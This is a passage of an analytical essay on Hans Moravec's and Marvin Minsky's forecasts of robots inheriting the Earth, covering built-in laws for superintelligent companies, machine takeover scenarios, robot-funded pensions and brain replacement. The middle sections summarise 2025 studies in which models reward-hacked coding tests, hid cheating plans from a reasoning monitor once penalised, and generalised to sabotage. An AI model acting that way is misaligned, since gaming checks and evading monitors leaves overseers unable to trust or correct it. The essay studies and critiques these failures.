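Companies built this way would be "happy to die to ensure their legality". Moravec cited the worker castes of social insects and mothers that sacrifice themselves for their young as evidence that servants can enjoy serving. Evolution can produce creatures that put others first, but in these examples the others are relatives, and natural selection favours the sacrifice because they share genes. Nothing comparable would keep a company loyal to its human customers if its designers made a mistake. Even honeybee workers sometimes lay their own eggs, which other workers eat, so their service to the colony is partly enforced.

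The police clauses are the most original part of the design. Humans could not restrain a superintelligent outlaw, so Moravec gave the job to machines of similar ability, which should greatly outnumber it. This arrangement works well if companies go wrong one at a time and for different reasons, such as an accident or sabotage.

Having companies police each other works badly if they all go wrong together, and Moravec's plan makes that more likely by giving every company the same core law. The companies enforcing that law would share any flaw in it with the companies they police. If all but one company misread a clause in the same way, the one that read it correctly might look like the rogue. Antitrust clauses would not help much, because each part of a split company would keep the same law. The police clauses also require rivals to act together, which the antitrust clauses discourage.

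### Creative interpretations

Moravec wrote that lawful companies would have no desire to cheat, but might sometimes find "creative interpretations of the laws". The laws would therefore need a period of tuning to make sure that companies followed the intended spirit.

This is consistent, because cheating means breaking a rule, while a creative interpretation obeys the rule as written. A company could sincerely love its built-in laws and still do something dreadful that they allow, because its designers installed the wording and not the intentions behind it. In the same essay, Moravec praised theorem provers because, given enough time and a correct description of the problem, they will find a solution "of whatever generality, subtlety and deviousness is required". A planner that good would be equally good at finding gaps in a law.

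When Platt pressed him on loopholes, Moravec conceded that a malfunction could produce a rogue corporation and described the police and antitrust provisions. Platt objected that this was a second set of rules for machines that had broken the first, and that the arrangement still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, and said everything would depend on how people created it. He thought writing the laws for these machines would be "the most important thing humanity ever does" and would occupy the best minds of the twenty-first century.

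By 2025, researchers could use large language models, which learn partly from rewards, to test how reliable tuning is. These models often find ways to earn a reward without doing what the reward's designers intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described training a model to write software and rewarding it when its code passed automatic tests. In many tasks the model learned to make the program quit before all the tests had run, or to skip them, and still got the reward, like a robot in Moravec's scheme that triggers its pleasure signal without cooking the dinner.

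The researchers could catch much of this because the model wrote out its reasoning before acting and often stated that it planned to cheat. A second model read the reasoning and flagged it. The researchers then tried penalising the first model for thoughts that the second model flagged. This pain signal responded to bad intentions the model wrote down, so with too much of it, the model stopped mentioning its plans to cheat but went on cheating.

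*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), an Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, bears on Moravec's worry about entangled modules. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways no one had rewarded, including sabotaging work and going along with malicious requests. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks it did by itself.

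The model was told about the cheats, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen unprompted. The experiment also gives Moravec some support, because several remedies worked. Preventing the cheating helped, and so did more varied safety training. A stranger remedy was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this case. It still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other kinds of misconduct.

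These results confirm Moravec's prediction about creative interpretations but weaken his expectation that a period of tuning would cure them. Tuning fixes the faults that people find, but it can also teach a system to hide a fault, or it can fix the fault only in the situations that people thought to test. A cleverer system would presumably be better both at finding loopholes and at recognising when it was being tested, so it is hard to see when the tuning would end.

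### An early safety proposal

The warning behind all this predates 1993. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in 1960 that we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire. Moravec went further and proposed a design that separated a machine's abilities from its wants, so that greater intelligence would not automatically bring different goals. He expected the parts of a reward system to interact unpredictably, wanted to test them before release, and added a second line of defence in case the first failed. People working on AI safety today would recognise all these ideas.

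Moravec lacked a way to check what a machine had learned. This is not too hard in his simplest robots, where an engineer could read the weights, see that the weight for the right hand is 1/8, and guess that something is in the hand's way. The engineer could do much less with thousands of weights that affect one another, or with a neural network, where a preference may be spread over billions of unlabeled numbers. For the superintelligent companies, Moravec proposed no inspection beyond watching what they did. A company that had merely learned to satisfy its detectors would behave identically to one that had absorbed the spirit of the law, until a situation arose in which it could satisfy the detectors without following that spirit.

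Simulation would not close this gap. Moravec himself thought that forethought works especially badly on things more complex than the thinker, and human voters adjusting a superintelligence's laws would be in that position. Other machines could help them, but the voters would need a reason to trust those machines.

The design also could not ensure that robots would preserve their built-in laws when they designed their own successors. Moravec expected fourth-generation robots to do this, following instructions as general as "make a smarter robot". A machine that values its laws has a reason to pass them on, since a successor without them would do things the machine dislikes. But it would have to write those laws into a more complicated mind and predict their effects there. If the interactions in a kitchen robot were too entangled for its makers to foresee, a superintelligence designing something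 cleverer than itself might face the same difficulty. Small errors could then build up from one generation to the next, even if no machine intended to abandon the laws.

Moravec's partial answer for machines on Earth was that human voters would go on directing the changes, but he expected the laws to fade in space and never claimed that the controls would last. *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* compared "tame" superintelligences to grown children whose elderly parents have persuaded them to provide care. With advance planning and diligent maintenance, people could induce such machines to protect and support them "for a while". He wrote that the future belongs to the "wild" intelligences beyond our constraints.

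## What would become of humans, and why did Moravec welcome it?

Moravec expected humans to live in comfort for some decades after robots took over their work, and then to lose the Earth to machines that had developed in space. He welcomed this. Some of his reasons address whether the outcome is good, while others show at most that nobody can prevent it.

### A pension from birth

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec started from an economic problem that would arise as robots took over farming and manufacturing and people moved into services, such as entertaining one another. A service economy works today because factory workers spend their wages on services, and service workers spend that money on food and goods. Once robots replaced the factory workers, money would flow into the robot industries and stay there, because robots don't buy services. In the extreme case, warehouses would fill with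 goods that nobody could afford.

Shareholders would still collect profits, so a small class of owners could live like feudal lords while everyone else competed to serve them. Moravec expected the majority to vote this arrangement out. He mentioned that James Albus, who led automation research at the US National Bureau of Standards, had proposed giving every citizen stock in trusts that own automated industries. Moravec's own plan used the American social security system. The government would tax robot companies, pay out the money as pensions and gradually lower the retirement age to birth. He told Blair that he saw no alternative, despite his "free-market reflexes", because there is little point in rewarding people for working harder when even their best work can't match a machine's.

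Moravec thought people would enjoy this. Hunter-gatherers in a good location could find several days' food in an afternoon, so he believed human instincts suit leisure better than office work. His modern examples were Switzerland and oil states such as Kuwait, where foreigners do much of the work and citizens live well. Kuwait is an awkward example, because Iraq invaded it in 1990, three years before the essay. Moravec acknowledged that poorer neighbours endangered such states. But rich people who rely on others for both labour and defence are safe only until someone stronger wants what they have, which he forecast would eventually happen.

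Humans would keep control through the laws built into the companies' software and through the vote, which Moravec called one of the very few advantages humans would retain. But the vote's power would be limited, because a community that taxed its robot companies too heavily would drive them away.

On Earth, people could improve their bodies within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further and become a machine would have to give up their legal status as a human being, including the pension, the vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would get enough money to set up a home in space, and complete freedom there. Moravec suggested that voters might let an emigrant leave behind a copy, psychologically altered to prefer staying.

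### Two endings

These emigrants, the Exes, would share the solar system with research stations whose parent companies had failed. In an interview that *Wired* published in October 1995, Moravec told Platt that the machines would then use up the nearby raw materials and sunlight. They would rarely fight, because fighting wastes energy and leaves both sides open to attack by a third. They would compete mainly by thinking, so they would shrink their parts to below the size of atoms and turn almost all their matter into computers. From outside, this would look like a warmly glowing region of space expanding towards Earth.

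"I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," Moravec said, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". According to Platt, this is because the machines would be so enormously superior that people would have no idea what had hit them. That is a fair reason to expect a quick takeover, but it makes the takeover painless only in the way that being killed in one's sleep is painless, which most people also object to.

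In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec had described a much milder future, with the Earth left to the meek as a nature preserve. The documentation of the 1991 festival of Ars Electronica, an Austrian organisation for art and technology, calls even this version a "horror scenario".

Moravec's other texts don't support the conclusion that he became more pessimistic between 1991 and 1995. In the *Analog* article, he had already predicted that humans would become a "parasitic drag" on the societies they shared with machines in space, and that the ratio of people to machines would approach zero. The 1993 essay reserves the Earth for the meek, but also warns that humans who wait too long to leave will probably be eaten. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a similar mix of reassurance and warning from *Robot*. Moravec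 predicted there that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live, but that taxes could prevent this, "perhaps for a long while".

The two endings are compatible if the nature preserve comes first and the takeover later. The preserve would then last only as long as Earth could defend itself. Moravec suggested that the companies' built-in laws might require them to defend the planet, but he also expected machines in space to develop faster than Earth's "tame economy". He gave no growth rates. As an illustration, if Earth's machines doubled their power every ten years and those in space every five, the machines in space would gain a factor of two on Earth's each decade, and a thousandfold lead for Earth would disappear in about a century.

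Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, doubts that the machines would replace us at all. In The Technium he argues that inventing a new niche is much easier than taking over an occupied one, and that most extinctions have other causes, such as comets or a changing climate. Moravec's counterexample, in the passage Joy quotes, was South America. After a land bridge joined it to North America, northern mammals eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Later fossil evidence has weakened this example, because many of the southern predators seem to have died out before their northern rivals arrived. But Kelly's point is only partly reassuring, because Moravec's machines begin in an empty niche and then try to take over the Earth once they have filled it.

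### The man in the office

Platt was struck by how cheerful Moravec was. He describes a friendly man, shy with strangers, who went through the whole forecast in about an hour and seemed to enjoy it. After each radical conclusion, Moravec would sit back contentedly and wait for his listener to catch up. Moravec considered his forecast at least 50% likely.

When Platt asked whether his work was manipulative, Moravec said that people like him might have a little influence, but "we're like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". Platt then asked about the rights of people who don't love the boulder. "They'll get used to it!" Moravec said, sounding slightly impatient, and he added that they should enjoy it because there would be so much wealth.

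Moravec also told Platt that he didn't drive, because having so much potentially dangerous mass under his control made him uneasy. He was more relaxed about the end of the human species, probably because he didn't think that anyone controlled progress the way a driver controls a car.

### Can anyone stop the boulder?

Moravec's argument that nobody can stop the new technologies rests mainly on competition. In a symposium talk transcribed in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, he took up some of Joy's concerns and put the possibility of stopping the technologies at "essentially zero". He said that they require no special materials, that people can develop them on a small scale, and that even a tiny improvement lets one company grow at another's expense. He recalled the choice American manufacturers faced in the late 1980s, when Japanese industry was doing so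 well: "automate, emigrate, or evaporate." In the *Analog* article he had argued similarly that the societies that can expand fastest will dominate sooner or later.

This explains well why no single company can stop. It is less convincing about governments, because Moravec's plan requires them to do something harder. Under the plan, voters tax superintelligent companies, ban robotic bodies on Earth and perhaps keep industry off the Moon. The pension is safe only if voters can enforce those rules on superintelligences. If they can, they could presumably also have slowed the development of such machines before about 2040, when people still ran the companies.

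Moravec could reply that voters like taxing wealth and dislike giving it up. That is probably true, and it makes a halt unlikely, though not impossible. Human cloning is a partial precedent, since there is still no confirmed case of a cloned person decades after Dolly the sheep. But cloning people would give no company much of an advantage, so this shows only that restraint can work when companies lose little by it.

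The fact that nobody can prevent an outcome isn't a reason to welcome it. Most people regard death as unavoidable and still don't look forward to it. In *The New Atlantis*, Charles Rubin argued that nothing in evolutionary theory obliges a species to give way to its successor. He pointed to Samuel Butler's nineteenth-century novel *Erewhon*, whose people fear that machines are the next stage of evolution and destroy most of them.

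Moravec sometimes wrote as though humans could steer the boulder. At the end of *Mind Children*, he said that humans had acquired enough foresight to choose their own goals and guide evolution, and that his book argued for a particular direction. He also told Platt that pushing towards "expanded possibilities" was by far the most productive use of his time. These claims are hard to reconcile with the mosquito comparison, because his pushing is productive only if it affects where the boulder goes, in which case he shares responsibility for its direction.

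### Growing up and letting go

Moravec most often welcomed the outcome on the grounds that machines would continue us as children do. The Futurist (1999) reported that he saw being surpassed as natural and didn't lament it. Even if we grant that robots are our heirs, the comparison with children is imperfect. In the *Wired* interview, the machines take the planet while humans are still living on it, and children don't normally displace their parents that way.

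The *Analog* article has a more interesting version of the argument. Moravec wrote that our biology already ensures each of us will die, and that any immortality we can hope for lies in our children and our culture, so we should be happy for our culture to become as capable as possible. The argument works for people who, beyond their own lives, care only about culture. But most people also care about particular people who will outlive them, such as their grandchildren, and a takeover might kill those grandchildren or leave them without descendants.

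Other writers have used the family comparison to argue for giving machines more freedom. Kelly likes Moravec's image and says parents raise children for an "inevitable letting go", since a child who never left their control would disappoint them. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson objected to people who would allow only totally "aligned" AIs, which he took to mean enslaved or mind-controlled ones.

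The roboticists are right that it would be strange to want total control over one's children. But parents who give a teenager independence know roughly what human adults are like, and live among other adults who can restrain the child if necessary. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligences, and Moravec expected the wild ones to outgrow every restraint.

### Comets and plagues

Moravec told Platt that sooner or later "something big" would come along that humans could not deal with, such as a change in climate, an unstable sun, an incurable disease or a large comet. He thought we could survive only by changing ourselves fundamentally. The *Analog* article had put this more forcefully, claiming that any attempt to hold back the growth of machine culture would almost certainly lead to "long term suicide".

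Rubin accepted that humanity can't last forever. But Moravec's argument depends on how soon a disaster is likely to wipe us out, and he didn't say. An asteroid like the one that killed off the dinosaurs hits the Earth about once in a hundred million years, so the chance of one in the next thousand years is about one in 100,000. Moravec gave at least a 50% chance to his own forecast that humans won't last long once the machines arrive. It makes little sense to accept that risk to escape a much smaller one. Diseases are a more serious threat than asteroids, especially if people engineer them, but the chance of one wiping out humanity would have to be very high to change the comparison.

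The machines don't need to replace us to protect us, either. In the 1993 essay, companies on Earth send intelligent machines to the asteroid belt, and Moravec expected these machines to tame asteroids that threaten Earth while still working for a parent company that answers to human voters. The danger from space is a good argument for building capable machines and for living on more than one planet, but not for freeing machines from human control.

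It is also unclear who would survive. Moravec said that "we" would, by changing ourselves. But in a passage from *Mind Children* that Rubin quotes, even people who move their minds into machines must "die bit by bit" to keep up with competitors, and their old memories and interests are at best archived. Something would survive the comet, but people who hope to survive it themselves have less reason to welcome this future.

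### The same old soap opera

Moravec also thought human life was getting repetitive. He asked Platt whether we really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera", since people had already played out most of the interesting scenarios. He described life as a set of stories and said there would be far more interesting ones in the future.

Human history might look this way to someone who had watched all of it, but each person lives only once, and a first love isn't dull just because billions of others have had one. Humans also might not get to enjoy the new stories. In 1991 Moravec himself had imagined people staring stupidly at their ultra-intelligent offspring, who would describe their discoveries in baby talk.

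His other writings contain two better answers to boredom. In the 1991 essay, a person whose mind now runs on a computer finds that boredom interrupts long projects, so they adjust the program to make it set in later. That is a much smaller change than replacing the species. In 1993 Moravec expected retired humans to split into thousands of communities with customs stranger than any known today, pursuing wisdom, pleasure, beauty and even banality further than anyone had before. He could hardly have expected this and also thought that humans had run out of interesting things to do.

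He made a related complaint to Platt, that people have "a Stone Age brain" suited to villages of about 200 relatives and friends, but live among millions of strangers and do work as unnatural to them as circus tricks are to animals. Most people would starve if we gave up technology, so he proposed that we change ourselves and build "robot children" suited to the new conditions. But by his own account, the robot-funded retirement would already fix most of this by letting people return to small communities and a life of leisure, which would make the mismatch a reason to want the retirement but not the takeover.

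### Living on as a memory

Moravec's most unusual reason for calm was that the machines might bring us back. He told Platt that they would be interested in us, as we are in the origins of life, and that with enough computing power they could trace atomic events backwards and recreate human civilisation with everyone in it. He added, with amusement, that they could use data compression to leave out anything redundant.

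An excerpt from Moravec's next book, printed with the Blair interview, explains why this would take little matter. Physics seems to allow a single hydrogen atom to store about a million bits of information. On that basis, he calculated that the matter in one human body could store the living worlds of a thousand galaxies. In this version, the machines record everything as they consume it, and people go on living as simulations without noticing the change.

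Recording people before taking their atoms is more plausible than reconstructing them afterwards. To reconstruct them, the machines would need information that has long since left the Earth as light, and small errors would grow quickly as the machines traced events back. But if people have to be recorded first, they would be preserved only if the machines chose to record them.

Moravec's comparison with the origins of life gives little reason to expect that the machines would treat us well. Biologists who study early cells are very curious about them, but feel no duty to give them a good life. Rubin thought we could not even count on the machines to be curious, since curiosity is a human trait. Moravec also expected the machines to run their copy of history many times, and a faithful copy would include the wars and plagues. He told Platt that robots were much more likely to resurrect us than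 our biological children were. That may be true, but our children are very unlikely to do it, so the comparison doesn't show that robots probably would.

Moravec also concluded that we are almost certainly in a simulation already. If the machines recreate our world *N* times, there are *N* + 1 versions of it, and only one is the original. Someone who can't tell which version they are in has a 1/(*N* + 1) chance of living in the original, or one in a thousand if there are 999 copies. Platt concluded from this that the human race is almost certainly extinct.

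The arithmetic is fine, but the conclusion depends on the machines making the copies and on simulated people having experiences like ours. The argument also gives us little reason to be calm about a machine takeover. If we are simulations, the takeover has already happened and we have no decision to make about it, but people in the original world do, and they can only hope that the machines will want to keep them.

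### One robot at a time

Moravec's remaining reason was freedom. "All I'm suggesting is that we give people a choice," he told Platt. People would decide whether to buy a robot that cleans the house, then whether to upgrade to one that learns, then to one that claims to be conscious, and finally to the fourth-generation robot that loves its owner. He expected people to want each of these, and nobody would force them to buy.

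He is probably right that people will buy the robots. But someone who buys a robot to clean the house hasn't agreed to the end of human rule, and is never given that choice. Joy had this kind of problem in mind when he wrote that small, individually sensible advances can add up to great power and great danger. His example of an unintended result was antibiotics. Each prescription may help a patient, but overuse has produced bacteria that the drugs can't kill.

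Refusing to buy a robot would not help much either. If a hundred million households want one, a single household that declines loses the convenience and barely affects how the technology develops. So everyone could make a sensible purchase and still end up with a result most of them would have voted against.

Changing course also gets harder. Joy reluctantly saw some merit in a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski argued that people would drift into such dependence on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide, without people ever handing over power or machines seizing it. In Moravec's forecast, a family that lives on a robot-funded pension and has no job to go back to would be in roughly that position. By then, the family might consult the robot itself about the next upgrade, and Moravec expected its manufacturer to understand their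 psychology well enough to steer them.

The more basic problem is that the purchases don't lead directly to the takeover. The last thing customers buy is a loving household robot, while the danger comes from a research station whose owner has gone bankrupt and from former humans who have left Earth. Customers don't choose the bankruptcy, and even if buying a robot counted as consent to everything robots later do on Earth, that consent would not cover these dangers.

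Moravec understood proper consent, because he required it of emigrants. A person who wants to become an Ex must renounce a specific list of rights, knows what they will get in return and can decide to stay. His plan for the species includes no such consent. He told Platt that progress "is inflicted on people", which is hard to reconcile with giving them a choice. At most, people would choose whether to own a robot, but not whether to live in a world that robots are transforming.

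The people who talk most confidently about such a future are often those building it. Spinney (2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* The host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that "we" were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically. Rubin had asked in 2003 whether this sort of "we" included a Chinese peasant.

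### What about people who say no?

Moravec's plan is quite generous to people on Earth who decline. They keep their pensions, votes and police protection, and can live in a comfortable imitation of an earlier period if they like. That may be fair compensation for losing a job, but it can't compensate people for losing the planet, because they wouldn't survive to use it.

Moravec thought humans would get used to robots taking over. According to Joy, the computer designer Danny Hillis similarly said that the changes from humans merging with robots would come gradually and that we would get used to them. People do adapt to a great deal, but they can get used to something without agreeing to it, even something they were right to oppose. They would also have little time to adapt if humanity died out soon after the takeover.

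People whose choices put everyone else's lives at risk owe the others more than a share of the profits. At a minimum, they owe them protection for as long as the danger lasts. Moravec could have partly met this obligation by requiring companies to shut down their space stations before going bankrupt. But he also promised emigrants complete freedom, and they too can grow into something that threatens the Earth. Protecting the people who stay would mean restricting the emigrants, perhaps forever. Moravec sided with the emigrants and never explained why the people who stay should accept that.

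### Did the wish come before the proof?

Near the end of the interview, Platt wondered which had come first, Moravec's wish to become more than human or his proof that it was a good idea. Moravec readily admitted to a personal obsession with robots. When asked what made him so different from other people, he said that he had been breast-fed, was a first child and had a loving mother, which must have made him confident about life. He also suggested, laughing, that his endorphin levels might have been "misadjusted early on". Platt guessed that Moravec was a very intelligent man who found the everyday world boring.

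Platt also asked whether the robots were a substitute for the biological children that Moravec could not have after treatment for cancer. Moravec said they were not, because he had been obsessed with robots long before the illness. He had also become a stepfather to his wife's two children. His answer counts against the theory about children but supports Platt's broader suspicion, because it means the obsession came well before his arguments. Moravec told Blair that as a child he had been very disappointed to realise that he wasn't a robot.

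Religion may also have influenced Moravec. He grew up Catholic and rebelled as a teenager, but he told Platt that his ideas about resurrection were in some ways close to those of early theologians. Platt thought a machine powerful and loving enough to recreate humanity was basically a god, except that people would build the first version.

None of this makes the arguments wrong. Many good ideas began as wishes, and people who fear the machines have wishes too. A better reason for suspicion is that Moravec kept changing his forecast for humans but not his attitude to it. He was untroubled when he expected machines to vastly outnumber people, when he expected people to keep the Earth, and when he expected them not to last long. If his verdict had depended much on the fate of humans, it should have changed at least once. In every version, minds keep growing and spreading through the universe,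 and that seems to be what he wanted.

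## What did Minsky argue in 1994?

In his *Scientific American* essay, Minsky argued that people want longer lives and better minds, and that biology can't give them much more of either. He concluded that they will use medicine to replace their organs, and eventually their brains, with manufactured parts until they have turned themselves into machines. Moravec, by contrast, expected humanity's successors to develop from kitchen robots.

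### Why medicine runs out

Minsky, using figures from the pathologist Roy Walford, wrote that the average lifespan was about 22 years in ancient Rome, 50 in developed countries in 1900 and 75 by 1994. But in every period hardly anyone lived past about 115. Medicine had allowed far more people to reach old age but had not extended the maximum lifespan.

Minsky's figure of 115 was already a little low. Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman, was 119 when the essay appeared and died in 1997 at 122 years and 164 days. Pearce and Raftery (2021), in *The maximum human life span will likely increase this century*, report that statisticians expect someone to break her record by 2100. But a 2016 study covered by Rappler found that the world's oldest person has usually been about 115 since the late 1990s. The oldest person alive in August 2026 had just turned 117 (ABC News, *World's oldest living person celebrates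 117th birthday*, 2026). Demographers still disagree about whether human lifespan has a fixed maximum (*Modelling the age distribution of longevity leaders*). Minsky's broader point holds up, since the average lifespan has risen by decades and the maximum by very little.

Minsky argued that natural selection favours genes for reproducing early and does little to preserve genes that keep adults alive once they have raised their young. A Mediterranean octopus stops eating and starves after spawning, but removing a certain gland makes it keep eating and live twice as long. Humans live almost twice as long as other primates, and Minsky guessed that perhaps a hundred genes account for this. He saw no guarantee that changing another hundred would add another century.

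Minsky argued that even if doctors cured every disease, bodies would still wear out. Cells make too many kinds of random chemical mistakes for any low-level scheme to correct. To repair larger damage, a body would need a catalogue of which cells belong where, much as many computers keep spare copies of their most important programs. No animal has such a catalogue, and Minsky thought evolution could not produce one because correcting errors would stop mutation, and the species could no longer adapt.

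That reason is doubtful, because a body could correct the genes in its heart and brain while those in its eggs and sperm kept mutating. In *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026) give the more standard explanation that perfect maintenance takes too many resources, and that offspring don't inherit the DNA in body cells anyway.

Their main result supports Minsky's conclusion. They modelled people who had cured every form of ageing except the mutations that build up in body cells. If people kept the death rate of a 30-year-old and had no such mutations, half would live for more than 1,750 years. With the mutations, that age falls to between 146 and 194. A liver can replace its cells and keep working for thousands of years, but neurons and heart muscle cells don't divide, so they limit lifespan. The model is crude, since it assumes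 that an organ fails when its number of cells falls below a threshold. Still, it suggests that repair would fail first in the heart, which Minsky called merely a clever pump, and in the brain.

Minsky argued that the brain would be harder to replace than other organs, because a patient who received someone else's brain would lose the knowledge and processes that made them who they were. He thought surgeons might replace worn-out regions with cultured fetal cells, which the rest of the brain could retrain, but that this would not make the brain better than before.

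### Checking the sums

He also wanted better brains, because he saw no sign that people were getting smarter. He asked whether Einstein was a better scientist than Newton or Archimedes. That comparison is weak evidence, since a physics student today can use much the same kind of brain to solve problems that defeated all of Newton's contemporaries. Minsky had better evidence from Thomas Landauer of Bellcore, a telephone research company. Landauer reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and later took memory tests. They never sustained a rate of learning and retaining more than about two bits per second for any extended period. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* explains that Landauer measured what people remember rather than guessing from the number of synapses.

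Minsky built several calculations on figures like this, and his arithmetic is right.

| Assumption | Minsky's result | Exact result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits a second, 12 hours a day, for 100 years | About 3 billion bits | 3.16 billion bits |
| Learning Shakespeare's works (130 million bits) at that rate | At least 4 years | 4.1 years |
| A million machines each place 1,000 parts a second to build a brain of a trillion parts | Minutes | 16 minutes 40 seconds |
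| One machine copies itself in a week, and so does every copy | A billion machines in under a year | 30 weeks |
| A mind runs a million times faster than ours | A year in half a minute, a lifetime in an hour | 32 seconds, and 114 years in an hour |

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits a second, across tasks from typing to solving a Rubik's cube. At that rate, a person would collect less than 4 gigabytes in a century, day and night. This is ten times Minsky's total, but it still fits on a key-ring memory stick. Like Minsky, Zheng and Meister found little evidence for photographic memory. Minsky's guess that skiing and painting have similar limits is less well supported. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the 10-bit limit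 seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement.

A person could still be hard to copy even if the total for memory is small. Minsky put the number of synapses in the brain at about a hundred trillion, or more than 30,000 for each bit that a person could later recall. He concluded that the brain has plenty of room. But a replacement brain would also have to reproduce its owner's temperament, habits and ways of thinking, and nobody knows how many synapses that would take.

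In his construction example, Minsky assumed that the builders already had the machines and knew what to build. That assumption matters much more than his giving the brain only a trillion parts, since with a part for every synapse the same machines would still need only about 28 hours. For the machines, he was relying on nanotechnology, the manufacture of materials and devices by placing each atom where the designer wants it. Nobody has yet built the general-purpose, self-copying assembler he had in mind.

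The million-fold speed comes from comparing computer chips with brain cells, but a mind built from fast chips could still be slow if each thought took a huge number of steps. Running a mind a million times faster would take a million times the computing power needed to run it at normal speed. By Moravec's 1998 estimate of the brain's computing power, that is about a million of the best graphics cards of 2025 for each person.

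### Electrodes first, then everything

Minsky expected people to start by adding devices to their brains. Researchers would learn how a region of the brain works, design a device to extend it, and connect the device through perhaps millions of microscopic electrodes in the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerves that joins the two halves of the brain. Eventually, they would replace every part of the brain.

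Recent work suggests that the accessories would help less than Minsky hoped. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes how many signals an implant can read from how fast a person can form and confirm something worth expressing. More electrodes can bypass a damaged pathway and reduce errors, but after that the person's own pace increasingly sets the limit. Zheng and Meister predict that Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, would use one to communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, a rate a telephone can already handle. Jiang allows that people may have a faster inner stream of thought that nobody has yet measured.

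If there is no such stream, people can't become much faster thinkers by adding devices to an unchanged brain. Engineers would have to replace the slow part that pays attention and makes choices, the part most people would be least willing to give up.

### "Yes, but they will be our children"

Minsky wrote that once people have replaced all their parts, they will have made themselves into machines. He asked whether machines will therefore replace us, and answered that it makes little sense to think in terms of "us" and "them". He preferred Moravec's suggestion that we think of the machines as our "mind-children". Minsky had used the same distinction himself in an earlier statement, quoted in *The Mind of the Machine*, where he doubted that "we will always be able to compete with them".

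In the last paragraph of "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", Minsky answers, "Yes, but they will be our children." The subtitle in *Scientific American* is also a yes, "as we engineer replacement bodies and brains", but there we inherit the Earth ourselves, in changed bodies, instead of our offspring.

These are very different outcomes. A child is a different person from its parents, and someone who replaces their neurons one at a time has not had a child. The word "child" suits Moravec's robots better, since manufacturers would build them as separate beings that grow up beside us. Platt introduced Moravec's forecast by writing that robots will "displace us as the dominant form of life". Minsky's main route involves no separate group that could displace us. By borrowing Moravec's word, Minsky made it easy to miss that he was now describing people who alter themselves rather than successors.

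Moravec also believed in the surgery, but he thought the result was dangerous because a converted human would have superhuman powers and none of the laws he wanted to build into companies. He would therefore make converts leave Earth. Minsky put no such restriction on what he expected "us" to become. The closest he came was to warn that we must keep control of things that might reproduce themselves, to which he added "(such as ourselves)".

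Minsky and Moravec also disagreed about how the machines would evolve. Minsky wrote of a new "unnatural selection" that could follow explicit plans and pass on acquired characteristics. A pianist's child has to learn the piano from the beginning, but a designer could give a new mind everything its predecessor had learned. The designer could also choose changes for a purpose instead of waiting for useful mutations to occur by chance. Biologists had spent a century learning not to think of evolution this way, and Minsky thought they might now have to change that rule. Moravec agreed about the planning but still expected Darwinian selection to determine the outcome in the end. Minsky didn't discuss what happens when the plans fail or conflict.

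### Is anyone replaced?

Gradually replacing a person's parts does not by itself replace the person, as the human body shows. Cook (2026) writes in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* that nearly all the large molecules in the brain except DNA last for months at most, while memories can last a lifetime. Francis Crick, a discoverer of DNA's structure, suggested that a protein could carry a chemical mark as part of a memory, and that marked proteins could put the same mark on newly made ones. The old proteins could then break down without the memory being lost. Cook compares this to the ship of Theseus, which lasted although its owners replaced every timber.

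If engineers could replace neurons as faithfully as cells replace their proteins, the patient would have a good claim to have survived. Minsky thought they could, because each system in the body has evolved to be insensitive to most of the detail in the smaller systems below it. A copy therefore needs only "just enough of the function of each part" to have the right effects on the others. The principle is sensible, but it doesn't identify which details matter. Most neuroscientists look for memories in the synapses, as Minsky did. Cook speculates that cells may also store them through gene activity in the nucleus, in which case a perfect copy of every synapse could lack much of the patient's memory.

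Minsky went from describing how to repair brains to describing how to manufacture them without mentioning the difference. The machines in his brain factory, which assemble a complete brain in 17 minutes, would produce a second brain and leave the first in the patient's head. Minsky identified a person with their knowledge and processes, so by his standard both brains would be the patient. If the hospital then disposed of the original, many people would say that the patient had died and been replaced by a copy.

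Improving a mind creates a further difficulty, even for a patient who survives every operation. At a million times human speed, the new mind could take in two million bits a second instead of two, or a human lifetime's worth of memories every 26 minutes. After a single day, its memories of being human could make up less than 2% of the total. People also change a great deal between the ages of five and fifty, but far more slowly.

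All this assumes that the replacement parts would support a conscious mind, which several philosophers denied. Minsky had "no patience" with them. He thought their proofs were all circular, because they assumed from the start that minds need a magical spark with no detectable properties. In his view, people understand things because they represent them in several ways and can switch when one fails, and anyone who saw a machine do this would think it conscious. That may be enough for an observer, but someone about to exchange their brain for a machine has more at stake, because if Minsky were wrong, they might lose consciousness without their friends ever noticing.

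### The three quarters who said no

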